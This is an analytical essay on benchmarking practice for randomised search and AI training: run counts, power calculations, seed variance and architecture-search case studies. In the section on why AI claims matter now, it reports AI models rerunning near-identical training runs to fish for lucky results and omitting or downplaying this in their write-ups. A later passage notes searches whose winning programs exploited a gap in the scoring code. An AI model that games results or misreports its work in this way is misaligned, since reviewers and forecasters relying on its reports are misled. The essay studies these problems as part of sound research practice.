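# Benchmarking rules from evolutionary computation and whether they should govern claims about AI training and architecture search

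## What is compared, and what a claim of improvement says

Evolutionary computation is the branch of computer science that studies search procedures loosely modelled on natural selection. People use these procedures when they can score any proposed solution but have no formula for the best one, as with the shape of a wing or the timetable of a factory. Because there are many such procedures and they make random choices, researchers in the field have spent decades working out how to benchmark them, that is, how to tell whether one is better than another.

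Machine learning has the same problem. Claims that a new training method beats an old one, or that an automated search has found a better neural network, are based on results from a procedure that involves chance, in many cases from a single run.

### A search with chance in it

A metaheuristic is a general-purpose search procedure, usually randomised, that looks for good solutions without a guarantee of finding the best one. Evolutionary algorithms are one family of metaheuristics. Suppose the task is to find ten numbers whose squares have the smallest possible sum. This is a standard test called the "sphere function", and the answer is ten zeros. A simple evolutionary algorithm starts by drawing 20 lists of ten random numbers. Each list is a candidate, and the 20 together are the population. The program scores each list by its sum of squares, then copies it and adds a small random amount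 to every number in the copy, which is the variation step. It scores the 20 copies and keeps the 20 lists with the lowest sums from among the originals and copies, which is selection. It then repeats both steps with the lists it kept. After 100 rounds it has scored 20 + 100 × 20 = 2,020 candidates. Scoring one candidate once is a function evaluation, so this search used 2,020 function evaluations.

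A run is one complete execution of a randomised procedure. Two runs of this program begin with different lists and add different amounts. This hardly matters on the sphere function, because it has only one valley and every run ends up there. Other problems have many valleys. A run ends well if some of its first candidates happen to lie near a deep one, but another run of the same program, with the same settings and on the same problem, may get stuck in a shallow valley where every small change makes the score worse.

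Computers generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a single number, the seed. Reusing a seed repeats the same run, while changing it gives a new one. Across many seeds, the final scores form a distribution with an average, a spread and perhaps a tail of bad failures. In *Benchmarking in Optimization*, a survey of good practice, Bartz-Beielstein, Doerr and colleagues (2020) describe performance as a series of random variables, one for each step of the algorithm and usually highly correlated. They add that researchers often store the seed so that others can replicate a result. A stored seed allows one run to be replayed exactly, but the replay doesn't show what results other seeds would have given.

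Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues distinguish an algorithm from an algorithm instance. CMA-ES, a well-known evolutionary algorithm, is an algorithm, and a particular program for it with a population of 8, a budget of 100 and a certain restart strategy is an instance. Likewise, the sphere function is a problem, and the sphere function in five dimensions with a fixed centre and scale is a problem instance. Experiments only test algorithm instances on problem instances, but people usually draw conclusions from them about algorithms and problems.

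### Training and model search in the same terms

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the candidate is a setting of the weights and the score is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. The training program starts from random weights. At each step, it takes a batch of examples, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves them all a little. It usually has one candidate instead of a population, and it changes that candidate in the calculated direction, whereas the evolutionary algorithm varies its candidates blindly. The starting weights and the order of the examples are still random. The computation used is measured in steps or in hours on graphics processors (GPUs).

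Architecture search automates the choice of a network's structure, meaning the number and kinds of layers and how they are connected. Each candidate is a structure, and its score is typically the accuracy the network reaches once trained, so a single function evaluation can include a whole training run. A search run is one execution of the whole search, while a training run is the training of one candidate model during or after that search. Both involve chance, because the search picks structures partly at random and each structure's score depends on the seed of its training run.

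Training the same network twice can produce different scores. On almost all of evolutionary computation's benchmark problems, by contrast, a given solution always gets the same score, according to *Benchmarking in Optimization*. For noisy problems, the survey argues that repeating the experiment is not enough, because real-world noise can change over time or depend on the state of the system. It also warns that counting function evaluations can mislead when some take longer than others. This problem affects architecture search too, since a large network takes longer to train than a small one.

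In code evolution, the candidates are programs. A language model repeatedly rewrites them, and an automatic evaluator scores them. The rewriting is the variation step, and it is normally random here too, since the model samples its output at random. If the program is a training script, code evolution becomes a search for training methods.

Several systems from 2026 follow this pattern or one close to it. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents with different specialities edit a training recipe, submit the experiment, read a score from an evaluator outside their control and use it to choose the next edit. An edit that improves quality can still fail if the model exceeds a size cap. *Athanor* (2026) gives an agent a base model (a language model before the later training that fits it for particular uses) and lets it diagnose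 weaknesses, write its own data and training programs, and run several experiments at once. The paper says that published reports on such training typically document the final recipe (the winning candidate, in the terms used here) rather than the path that led to it (the search run).

*FML-bench* (2026) compares the agents themselves as search algorithms, using a design that would be familiar to researchers in evolutionary computation. It runs six research agents, including a code-evolution program called OpenEvolve, three times independently on each of 18 tasks, with 100 optimisation steps per run. This gives 324 runs and a budget of 32,400 steps. All six agents use the same language model, GPT-5.4, so differences in results should come from the search strategy.

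### Method claims and artefact claims

A method claim is a claim that one procedure tends to give better results than another. Suppose a team announces a new optimiser, the rule for updating a model's weights during training, and reports that it reaches a given loss in 20% fewer steps than the usual one. People care about this because they intend to use the optimiser themselves, with other seeds and probably with other models and data, so the claim is about runs that nobody has made yet. One training run with each optimiser provides only one draw from each of two distributions of results. If the two optimisers were equally good, the new one would still come out ahead about half the time.

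Bartz-Beielstein and Preuss (2008), in *Experimental Research in Evolutionary Computation*, a conference tutorial, write down the basic procedure for testing such a claim. Select a problem instance P, run algorithm A on it n times, run algorithm B on it n times, and compute the difference in means,

d(A, B, P, n) = (1/n) Σ (x_A,i − x_B,i),

where x_A,i is the score that A reached in its i-th run. If low scores are good, a positive d favours B. With n = 1 the formula still returns a number, but nothing in the data indicates how far that number would move under new seeds.

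An artefact claim is a claim that a particular product, such as a program, a trained model or a mathematical construction, has a stated property. For example, one packing problem is to place 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. If someone publishes a list of centres and radii and claims a record, anyone can check it. Every centre must be at least its circle's radius from each side of the square, and the centres of each of the 325 pairs of circles must be at least the sum of their radii apart. The sum of all 26 radii must also exceed the old record. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on how many times the search failed before it found this packing, or on what another run would find.

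The same paper can make both kinds of claim. "This packing is the best known" is an artefact claim, while "our search is better at finding packings" is a method claim, for which the record alone is rather weak evidence. *AutoScientists* (Gao, 2026) makes a method claim when it reports that a team of AI agents working on the training of a small language model reached a target score 1.9 times faster than Autoresearch, an earlier single-agent program, under matched experimental budgets.

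The training script that such a search produces is harder to classify. It is an artefact in that it is a fixed file, but people want to know whether it trains better models. Because training is random, that is again a method claim, now about the script instead of the search. A claim about a trained model's score on a given test is an artefact claim, because the weights are fixed and anyone who has them can measure the score (leaving aside any randomness in how the model produces its answers). Whether a claim is about a method or an artefact depends much more on its exact wording than on the kind of object it describes.

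### How evolutionary computation came to have rules

Except for theoretical work, papers in evolutionary computation have included benchmark experiments since the 1960s. Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues recall that early researchers could repeat an experiment only very few times, whereas researchers can now run a new algorithm hundreds of times. Researchers took longer to agree on what to do with the results.

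In *Experimental Research in Evolutionary Computation*, an earlier version of the tutorial, Bartz-Beielstein and Preuss (2006) give what they call a "totally subjective" history, in which researchers before 1980 compared mean values and used no statistics. Their example is a study of particle swarm optimisation, a metaheuristic in which candidates move through the search space like a flock. The study reports mean scores, such as 96.1725 on one test function in ten dimensions, and concludes that the method "always converges very quickly". Particle swarm optimisation dates from 1995, so researchers evidently continued this practice after 1980.

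Researchers began using standard deviations, t tests and p values between 1980 and 2000, and better statistical tools from about 2000. Bartz-Beielstein and Preuss still found these insufficient. Their tutorial presents a comparison with 50 runs per algorithm and 200,000 function evaluations per run, in which algorithm A significantly outperforms algorithm B on five test functions. But the study used population sizes of 20 and 200, and it set the crossover rate (how often the program mixes two candidates) to 0.1 in A and 1.0 in B. A reader cannot tell whether the algorithm or its settings caused the difference. Bartz-Beielstein and Preuss describe this as "adequate statistical methods, but wrong scientific conclusions".

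Another of their cases concerns two rules for sharing jobs among the processors of a parallel computer. Under the first rule, a processor passes work to its right-hand neighbour; under the second, it passes work to whichever neighbour has less to do. The numbers of processors and jobs explained 74% of the variance in running time, and the choice of rule explained almost none, even though the second rule sounds better. Load balancing helps only when some processor runs out of work, which seldom happened in the chosen set-up, so the experiment mostly measured the effect of its test problems.

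In the 1980s some researchers claimed that one algorithm could outperform all others on average. The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, show that no search algorithm is better than another when averaged over all possible problems. How much this matters in practice is open to dispute, because the problems people want to solve have compact descriptions and are nothing like a sample of all possible ones. Still, the theorems made it seem incomplete to call an algorithm "better" without saying on which problems. Bartz-Beielstein and Preuss wanted experimenters to ask what exactly an algorithm is good for instead of which algorithm is better. Their nine-step protocol puts planning and a scientific thesis before any statistical hypothesis, and ends with interpretation.

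The 2020 survey collects the field's advice on eight topics: the goals of a study, the choice of problems, the choice of algorithms, performance measures, the analysis of results, experimental design (including the number of runs), presentation, and reproducibility. More than a dozen researchers wrote it after an October 2019 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. They hoped to arrive at guidelines, or "rules", that authors and reviewers would accept, but acknowledged that the field had not yet done so. Some journals set minimum standards, but good practice had not become a requirement everywhere. The survey suggests that this was because sound studies are complicated and practical guidance was missing. Anyone applying these rules to AI would therefore be taking them from a field that follows them unevenly.

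### Why AI claims raise the question now

For most of this history, experiments were run by people, who could try only a limited number of ideas. By late 2026, AI agents do much of this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents help the company's researchers write code faster and run more experiments, and that it now has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up, subtitled "The jagged frontier", lists research experiments among the outputs OpenAI measures. Running more experiments makes a real discovery more likely, but it also makes it more likely that a lucky random seed will be mistaken for one.

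For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two AI models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Both models made little progress and began to repeat nearly identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns at all. Owen and Bye discovered the reruns when they reviewed the submissions, and excluded the resulting gains. Someone who had read only the write-ups would have counted two new training methods. After the adjustment, Fable 5 had no improvement, and Sol had 15% of the gain that human researchers had achieved with a comparable technique.

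Forecasts of AI progress and at least one company's safety policy now depend partly on evidence of how much AI contributes to research. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times unsurprising, and attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Largely on that evidence, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy sets a similar threshold, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained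 rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. On Cotra's reading, the company has already crossed it.

METR's estimate draws on many kinds of evidence, so it does not depend on any one training experiment. Outsiders cannot rework it, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. But such judgements are partly based on claims that some method, architecture or agent does better than its rivals, and each of these claims concerns a procedure that involves chance. Evolutionary computation has rules for claims of this kind. It developed them largely on test functions that a computer can score thousands of times with little computation, and that give the same score every time, whereas one evaluation in AI may be a long training run with a noisy result. Should the rules still govern claims about AI training and architecture search, and if so, which rules should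 apply to which claims?

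## How many independent runs a comparison needs

Researchers in evolutionary computation agree that methods should be compared by their averages over several runs instead of by single runs, but they disagree on how many runs are enough. The numbers in common use differ by a factor of nine.

### The numbers in common use

To demonstrate IOHprofiler, a software package for comparing search algorithms, Doerr, Ye and colleagues (2019) ran twelve algorithms eleven times each on 23 test problems in four sizes, for a total of 12,144 runs (*Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler*). COCO, a widely used platform for problems with continuous variables, recommends 15 runs per problem. Jakob (2021), in *Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully*, a guide for practitioners based on 30 years of applications, advises at least 30 runs per setting, preferably 50, and never fewer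 than 10. Chicco and Mazza (2020), in *Metaheuristic Optimization of Power and Energy Systems*, recommend a minimum of about 100, and thousands if the problem is quick to solve. They were responding to the many papers that apply a newly named metaheuristic to an electricity-grid problem and declare it superior. They say that a comparison supports no conclusion if each method ran only once.

Computing time explains part of the spread. Jakob accepts fewer runs when each takes a long time to compute, although this weakens the evidence. But Campelo and Takahashi (2018), in *Sample size estimation for power and accuracy in the experimental comparison*, found no established rule behind the usual 30 or 50. No fixed number could be right for every comparison, because the number needed depends on how much results vary from run to run and how small a difference the experimenter wants to detect.

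### Calculating the number

Suppose the results of two methods both have a standard deviation of σ from run to run, and one method is truly better by δ on average. If each method gets n runs, each method's average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), which is the standard error of the comparison.

By convention, experimenters accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference, in either direction, when the methods are equally good. This means announcing one only if the averages lie at least 1.96 standard errors apart. They also usually want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of announcing the difference when it is real. The observed difference scatters around δ, and in 80% of experiments it comes out above δ minus 0.84 standard errors. To clear the threshold that often, δ has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

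δ = (1.96 + 0.84) σ√(2/n), and therefore n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ².

The constant in front of σ²/δ² is about 15.7. If the true gain equals the run-to-run standard deviation, each method needs about 16 runs. If the gain is half the standard deviation, each needs 63, and if it is a quarter, 251. The formula assumes that results are normally distributed, that both methods have the same spread, and that σ is known. Estimating σ from the same runs adds one or two runs to each figure.

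Under the same assumptions, the chance that a single run of each method ranks them in the wrong order is Φ(−δ/(σ√2)), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This chance is about 24% for a gain of one standard deviation, 36% for half a standard deviation, and 43% for a quarter, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

| Runs per method | Who recommends or used it | Smallest gain detected with 80% power | Chance of a wrong ranking if the true gain is 0.5σ |
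|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.0σ | 36% |
| 3 | – | 2.3σ | 27% |
| 11 | Doerr and colleagues | 1.2σ | 12% |
| 15 | COCO | 1.0σ | 9% |
| 30 | Jakob, as a minimum | 0.7σ | 3% |
| 50 | Jakob, preferably | 0.6σ | 0.6% |
| 100 | Chicco and Mazza | 0.4σ | under 0.1% |

The last column sets a lower standard than the one before it. An engineer choosing between two optimisers that use the same amount of compute can take the one with the better average after a few runs and will be right more often than not. Someone who publishes a claim that one optimiser is better asks other people to rely on it, and 80% power at a 5% error rate is a modest standard for such a claim.

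The calculation needs a value for σ, and a few runs give only a poor estimate. If results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the value computed from three runs. With ten runs, it narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the computed value. A single run gives no estimate, so the 4.0σ in the first row helps only someone who already knows the spread from elsewhere.

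The experimenter also has to choose δ, which Campelo and Takahashi call the minimally relevant effect size, meaning the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They want experimenters to fix it in advance. They object to simply making as many runs as the computer allows, because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. For example, *LESS* (Gandhi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses CMA-ES to search for image-classification networks. The networks it found had an average accuracy of 93.19%, against a published 93.23% for an older method, FairNAS. Given the spreads reported for the two, establishing that gap of 0.04 points would take nearly 1,200 runs of each. Hardly anyone choosing between them would care about the difference, especially as a LESS search takes seven minutes and the published time for FairNAS is over two and a half hours (on different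 hardware).

### More runs or more problems

The calculation so far covers a single problem, but most claims about methods concern a whole class of problems. Campelo and Takahashi therefore treat the number of runs on each problem instance and the number of instances as separate sample sizes.

A short calculation shows why the split matters. Suppose the true gain differs from one instance to another, with a standard deviation of τ. An experimenter draws N instances from the class and runs each method n times on each. The variance of the estimated average gain is then

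τ²/N + 2σ²/(Nn).

Since Nn is the total number of runs per method, the second term is the same however those runs are divided among instances. The first term shrinks only if there are more instances. With 300 runs per method and τ equal to σ, the standard error of the average gain is 0.33σ for 30 runs on each of 10 instances, and 0.10σ for one run on each of 300 instances. Campelo and Takahashi credit this result to Mauro Birattari, who showed that the most accurate estimate for a problem class comes from using as many instances as possible, if necessary with a single run on each.

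They accept the result but don't think it settles the matter, because one run per instance reveals very little about how an algorithm behaves on any particular instance. Their procedure calculates the number of instances from the minimally relevant effect size and the desired power. It then repeats runs on each instance until the estimated difference between the two algorithms is as precise as the experimenter requires. Researchers with a fixed benchmark suite can use all of it and calculate the resulting power.

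Campelo and Wanner (2019), in *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms*, extend the procedure to more than two algorithms. Their case study has 21 variants of simulated annealing, another metaheuristic. Comparing every pair of variants takes 210 tests, whereas comparing one reference variant with the other 20 takes 20. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so every test has to meet a stricter threshold, which requires more instances. They also warn against pseudoreplication, which here means counting runs as if they were instances. Thirty runs on each of ten instances give ten observations about the problem class, and an analyst who enters them as 300 will report far more confidence than the data justify.

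### What 15 and even 50 runs can miss

The power calculation assumes bell-shaped results. Vermetten, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Impact of Undersampling on the Benchmarking and Configuration*, examined what happens with results from real search algorithms. They used the 24 noiseless test functions from COCO, each in five dimensions, and a version of CMA-ES with ten interchangeable components and four numerical settings, which together make up a configuration. For each function, they took the configurations that irace, a program for tuning algorithms, had generated in an earlier study (typically over 200) and ran each one 200 more times. These verification runs, at least 960,000 in total, gave a close estimate of each configuration's true average. The researchers scored each run by how quickly it passed a series of 51 quality targets, with lower scores being better.

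They then imitated an ordinary benchmarking study. For each function, they took 33 good configurations, the last that irace generated. They drew a random sample of 2, 5, 10, 15, 25 or 50 from each configuration's 200 scores, declared the configuration with the best sample average the winner, and looked up how much worse its true average was than that of the best configuration. They repeated this 5,000 times for every function and sample size. More runs always helped, but on some functions the declared winner could still be 10% or more worse than the best configuration after 50 runs of each, and the gap was larger with COCO's 15 runs.

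The reason is that the winner had often been lucky. On one function, every configuration had a small share of runs that went very badly. In a small sample these disasters may simply be missing, and the average then looks much better than it should. With 33 configurations in the contest, some mediocre one is quite likely to have such a sample. (Choosing among 33 similar candidates is harder than comparing two, which should be kept in mind before applying the 10% figure to a contest between two methods.)

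Vermetten and colleagues also measured how often comparisons of two configurations pick the wrong one. For each function, they drew 10,000 random pairs and compared each pair 500 times, using 15 runs per configuration each time. On one of three functions they discuss in detail, errors quickly became rare as the true difference grew. On the other two, errors remained common at much larger differences. When the researchers replaced the real scores with normally distributed ones that had the same averages and standard deviations, the error rates hardly changed on the first function but did change on the other two. The errors therefore depended partly on the shape of the distribution, which the formula for n does not include. Significance tests reduced the number of wrong decisions, mostly by returning no decision. On one difficult function, though, both tests they tried were wrong in more than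 5% of comparisons even for some pairs whose true averages differed by as much as 60%.

Racing is an alternative to fixing the number of runs in advance. All candidates get a few runs, a statistical test eliminates the clearly worse ones, the survivors get another run, and so on until only a handful remain. This puts more runs into comparing candidates that are hard to separate. irace works this way, but on some of the harder functions its final selection was at least 10% worse than another configuration it had tried, and Vermetten and colleagues report examples of over 20%. They also simulated 1,000 races per function under several elimination rules. Every form of racing was much more reliable than giving all candidates the same few runs and picking the best average, but no rule was best on every function. Races with the Friedman test, a common choice, did rather poorly on some of the functions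 where irace's selection had fallen furthest short. Races with the t-test did well, but largely because they used far more runs, as the test often eliminated no candidates.

Racing allocates runs more efficiently, but it can't protect against a disastrous run that has not yet appeared in the sample. Vermetten and colleagues conclude that the recommended number of runs should vary by function, and that researchers should publish larger sets of runs because others reuse the same few results in many comparisons.

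### Run counts in architecture search

In architecture search, the number of runs has depended largely on how much compute a method needs. Gandhi and colleagues list the run counts behind the published results of 14 methods on NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark with stored results for 15,625 small networks. The methods that need little compute, including random search, have 500 runs each. Most of the methods that must spend hours training a large shared network during the search have three. LESS itself has 24 runs on one image dataset and eight on each of two others.

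Gandhi and colleagues used 24 runs for one of their internal comparisons, which was enough. A short extra training step raised validation accuracy by 0.58 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.59 in each group, and the formula gives 17 runs per group for those values. Another comparison had eight runs. A variant of the program averaged 89.03%, against 90.04% for the standard version. This difference is larger, but most of it came from two searches in which the variant chose a very bad network, the same pattern of rare, severe failures that Vermetten and colleagues found. With spreads like those, the formula gives about 37 runs, and Gandhi and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive.

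Searches driven by a language model usually get even fewer runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues write in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) that papers on code evolution typically use one seed and sometimes up to three. They ran three search strategies with 40 seeds each on five tasks. On a task about planning data transfers, a strategy called EvoX had the lowest average score for a single search but the highest expected score for the best of forty. The single-search averages also came from all 40 seeds, so this reversal wasn't luck. Someone who plans to run many searches and keep the best result wants a method that occasionally does very well, and measuring how often it does so takes more runs than measuring its average. A few runs can also miss rare failures. In two of one strategy's 40 searches on another task, the winning program exploited a gap in the scoring code. Three searches would have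 had only about a 14% chance of revealing this problem.

In *GraphIR*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made more runs than is usual. GraphIR gives the language model a structured description of each candidate network along with its code. On a small classification task, they ran it with ten seeds for convolutional networks and six for each of three other network types. They used three seeds for each alternative form of description and one for plain OpenEvolve, the system on which all these methods run. GraphIR reached an average accuracy of 71.55% with a standard deviation of 2.14, and the best alternative reached 70.10% with a standard deviation of 3.47. If those figures were exactly right, showing the difference with 80% power would take about 62 runs of each, or some 230 hours (under ten days) on one consumer graphics card at the reported running times. The single run of plain OpenEvolve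 scored 59.10%, nearly six of GraphIR's standard deviations below GraphIR's average, so GraphIR probably does rank higher, unless OpenEvolve's results vary far more than GraphIR's do.

GraphIR's own results also show that three runs can be too few. To find out which parts of the description mattered, Liu and colleagues removed them one at a time, with three seeds per version. The complete version scored 73.53% and the version without information on the connections between layers scored 71.53%, with standard deviations of 0.83 and 0.40. Although this gap is more than twice the larger standard deviation, the complete version had averaged 71.55% over ten seeds, almost the same as the reduced version. The two experiments may have measured accuracy slightly differently, as the figure in the second is labelled "max test accuracy".

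*Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenArchEvo, a system that searches for spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses to save energy. Its main search ran once, training 151 new architectures and using an estimated 132 GPU-days. Running sixteen such searches, enough to detect a gain of one standard deviation, would take over 2,100 GPU-days for each method in the comparison.

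One search is enough to support the artefact claim that OpenArchEvo found a particular network with a particular score, but it only weakly supports the method claim that OpenArchEvo searches better than ASI-Arch. ASI-Arch, an earlier system, also ran once and trained only 39 architectures. Zhao and colleagues repeated some smaller searches three times. In one of these studies, the complete system's best network had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) of 56.2, against 57.3 to 57.5 for three simplified versions. They pooled the three runs of each version before computing these figures, so readers cannot judge whether a gap of about one point would recur with new random seeds.

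Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, report both single and repeated runs, which allows a direct comparison. In their system, AgentNAS, a language model designs a network and proposes alternatives for its parts, and a conventional search then looks for the best combination. The main results cover 17 tasks with one run each, and AgentNAS beats the published rivals on 11 of them. Jeong and colleagues then repeated six tasks with ten seeds, and on all six the run in the main results was better than the ten-run average. On the Spherical task, the single run had an error of 38.7%, against 48.2% for the best rival, but the ten-run average was 45.2%, which cuts the lead from almost ten points to three. On the Language task, the single run had an error of 0.49%, against a rival's 2.08%, but the ten-run average was 2.10%, about equal to the rival's.

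Jeong and colleagues also used the ten seeds to test whether the conventional search improves on the language model's own design. On Spherical, the search reduced the average error from 47.4% to 45.2%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points in both cases. By the formula, detecting that difference takes about 51 runs of each. But the search starts from the design the language model produced earlier in the same run, so the two scores tend to be good or bad together. If their correlation is ρ, comparing them pair by pair multiplies the required number of runs by 1 − ρ. Ten pairs were enough to show a significant improvement on Spherical and on two of the other five tasks.

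The 17 single runs follow Birattari's recommendation to divide the budget into one run on each of many instances. They are better evidence that AgentNAS tends to design better networks across tasks of this kind than 17 runs on Spherical would be, provided the tasks are representative and the rivals' published scores are comparable. *FML-bench* also spreads its runs across many tasks, with three runs per agent on each of 18 tasks. A claim about a single task, such as AgentNAS's ten-point lead on Spherical, still needs repeated runs on that task.

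## What has to vary between runs of a training or search method

The formula for the number of runs assumes that the runs are independent. Runs on a test function are easy to make independent, because a new seed changes every random choice. Producing a trained model takes several stages, and an experimenter can repeat only the last one. Each repetition then counts as a run, even though all of them share the random outcomes of the earlier stages.

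Suppose single results have a variance of σ², and a share ρ of it comes from the stages that stay fixed. As an estimate of how well the whole method works, the average of k runs then has a variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Adding runs shrinks only the second term. If ρ is 0.3, ten runs are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 3.3. Which stages have to vary depends on the claim.

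| What changes from run to run | What the average estimates |
|---|---|
| The model's sampled answers | How well one trained model does on one set of questions |
| The test questions too | How well that model does on questions of this kind |
| The initial weights and data order | How well one training program works |
| The program | How well an idea works when someone implements it |
| The search | How well a search method works |

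### Initial weights, data order and other seeds

Machine learning researchers have often varied only the initial weights between runs. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, tested whether this was enough on five tasks, including image classification and predicting how protein fragments bind. They made 200 training runs for each source of randomness, changing only that source. The sample of data, which they varied by redrawing the training set at random and testing on the examples left out, produced the most variance. New initial weights generally produced less than half as much, about the same as a new order of examples. They also retuned settings such as the learning rate 20 times with each of three methods, which added about as much variance as the initial weights did. Altogether, the noise was about as large as a typical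 published improvement.

Bouthillier and colleagues advise randomising as many sources of variation as possible in every run. This makes individual results noisier but their average more accurate, because the results are less correlated (ρ in the formula above is lower). Repeating the tuning for every run would be ideal, but it takes 51 times as much compute as tuning once and randomising everything else.

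Thomas's blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* describes a similar experiment with a language model of 163 million parameters, in which each run cost about $50. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, had lowered the model's test loss by 0.014, from 3.692. Repeating the original run with the same seed on another machine gave a bit-for-bit identical model. Two new seeds gave losses of 3.673 and 3.654, so changing the seed alone could lower the loss more than gradient clipping did.

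Thomas then gave the initial weights and the rest of training separate seeds, with three runs per condition. The standard deviation was 0.0155 when everything varied, 0.0070 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0050 when only the randomness during training did. (The post gives 0.0121 and 0.0087 for the last two because Thomas left out the division by the number of runs.) Thomas concludes that most of the noise comes from the initial weights, but three runs are too few to show this. If the two sources really produced equal spreads, samples of three would still differ by at least this much about two-thirds of the time. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs per condition for a model of 300 million parameters. Its standard deviations were almost equal for the two sources, at 0.0076 for the initial weights and 0.0072 for the data order, and 0.0082 when both varied.

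These figures can make varying only the data order look more adequate than it is. It produces 88% of the full spread, but variance goes with the square of the spread, so about 23% of the variance stays fixed. If the estimates from five runs are right, ten such runs give only about as much information as three independent ones. The sources of noise also overlap, so fixing one removes less noise than its own figure suggests. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports that in one image generator, varying only the random noise added during training, only the initial weights or only the data order reproduced 77%, 67% and 51% of the full standard deviation, respectively.

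Changing the seed does not always change every random step in a run. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) gives standard deviations over three seeds, but the training program never passed the seed to the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order. The paper discloses this, calls the spread a lower bound and gives a one-line fix. Two methods can also make different random choices from the same seed. Thomas points out that adding parameters to a model changes the sequence in which the program draws random numbers, and with it the initial weights.

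When two methods share the same random choices, comparing them seed by seed removes much of the noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a short phase of training on artificial data before the normal training of a 3-billion-parameter model. Over three seeds, the average benchmark score without this phase was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and adding it raised the score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the data order, so the gain does not depend on one particular choice of either.

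In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released the largest public set of repeated language-model training runs. They trained 45 new versions of the Pythia models which, with the five originals, gave ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each new run had different initial weights and different batches of data. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden spikes in the loss and poor final scores. If a fifth of all such runs fail, an experimenter who makes three runs has a 51% chance of seeing no failure. Statistics of the weights showed signs of failure long before the scores did, but reliable predictions required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping bad runs early would save little computation.

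Even the models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Two models that differed only in their seed had an agreement score of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models of 1.3 billion parameters, even when the data order was fixed. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, were relatively steady.

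Few people can afford to train a much larger model more than once. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the variation from a single run, using the scores of the last few saved versions of the model. This helps judge whether a small difference means anything. But these versions all share the same starting weights and history, so they cannot show how lucky the run as a whole was.

### A search and the network it found

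Architecture search adds another stage, in which researchers often train the winning network several times to get a reliable score. These runs measure how well that network performs, but they don't show what another search would find.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, measured the variation from both the search and the training of the network it finds. They used random search with weights shared among candidates, and each search kept the best network from four trials. The network from the first search had an average error of 2.85% over ten training seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.08 points. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 0.025 points, which a reader could mistake for the uncertainty in the search method's result. Five more searches gave networks with average errors of 2.86%, 2.88%, 2.95%, 2.98% and 3.00%. The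 standard deviation of the six averages is 0.065 points, more than twice that standard error. The first search, whose result was used in the main comparison, had the lowest average error of the six.

Results can vary far more between searches than between training runs of the same network. In *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*, Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) built networks from basic operations such as additions and matrix multiplications, without ready-made layers. They ran three searches and trained each resulting network three times on six small sequence tasks. On a memorisation task, the three networks scored 99.75%, 4.20% and 35.83%, with standard deviations of at most 0.7 points. Averaged over all six tasks, they scored 83.9%, 65.9% and 65.5%, compared with 84.2% for Mamba, an established design. Someone who retrained only the first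 network, however many times, could still conclude that the search usually matches Mamba.

Woehrle and colleagues acknowledge this variance. They mainly claim that such a search *can* find capable models, and one good network is enough to support that. Retraining still matters for judging the network itself, because the first one averaged 90.1% on a compression task with a standard deviation of 11.5 points.

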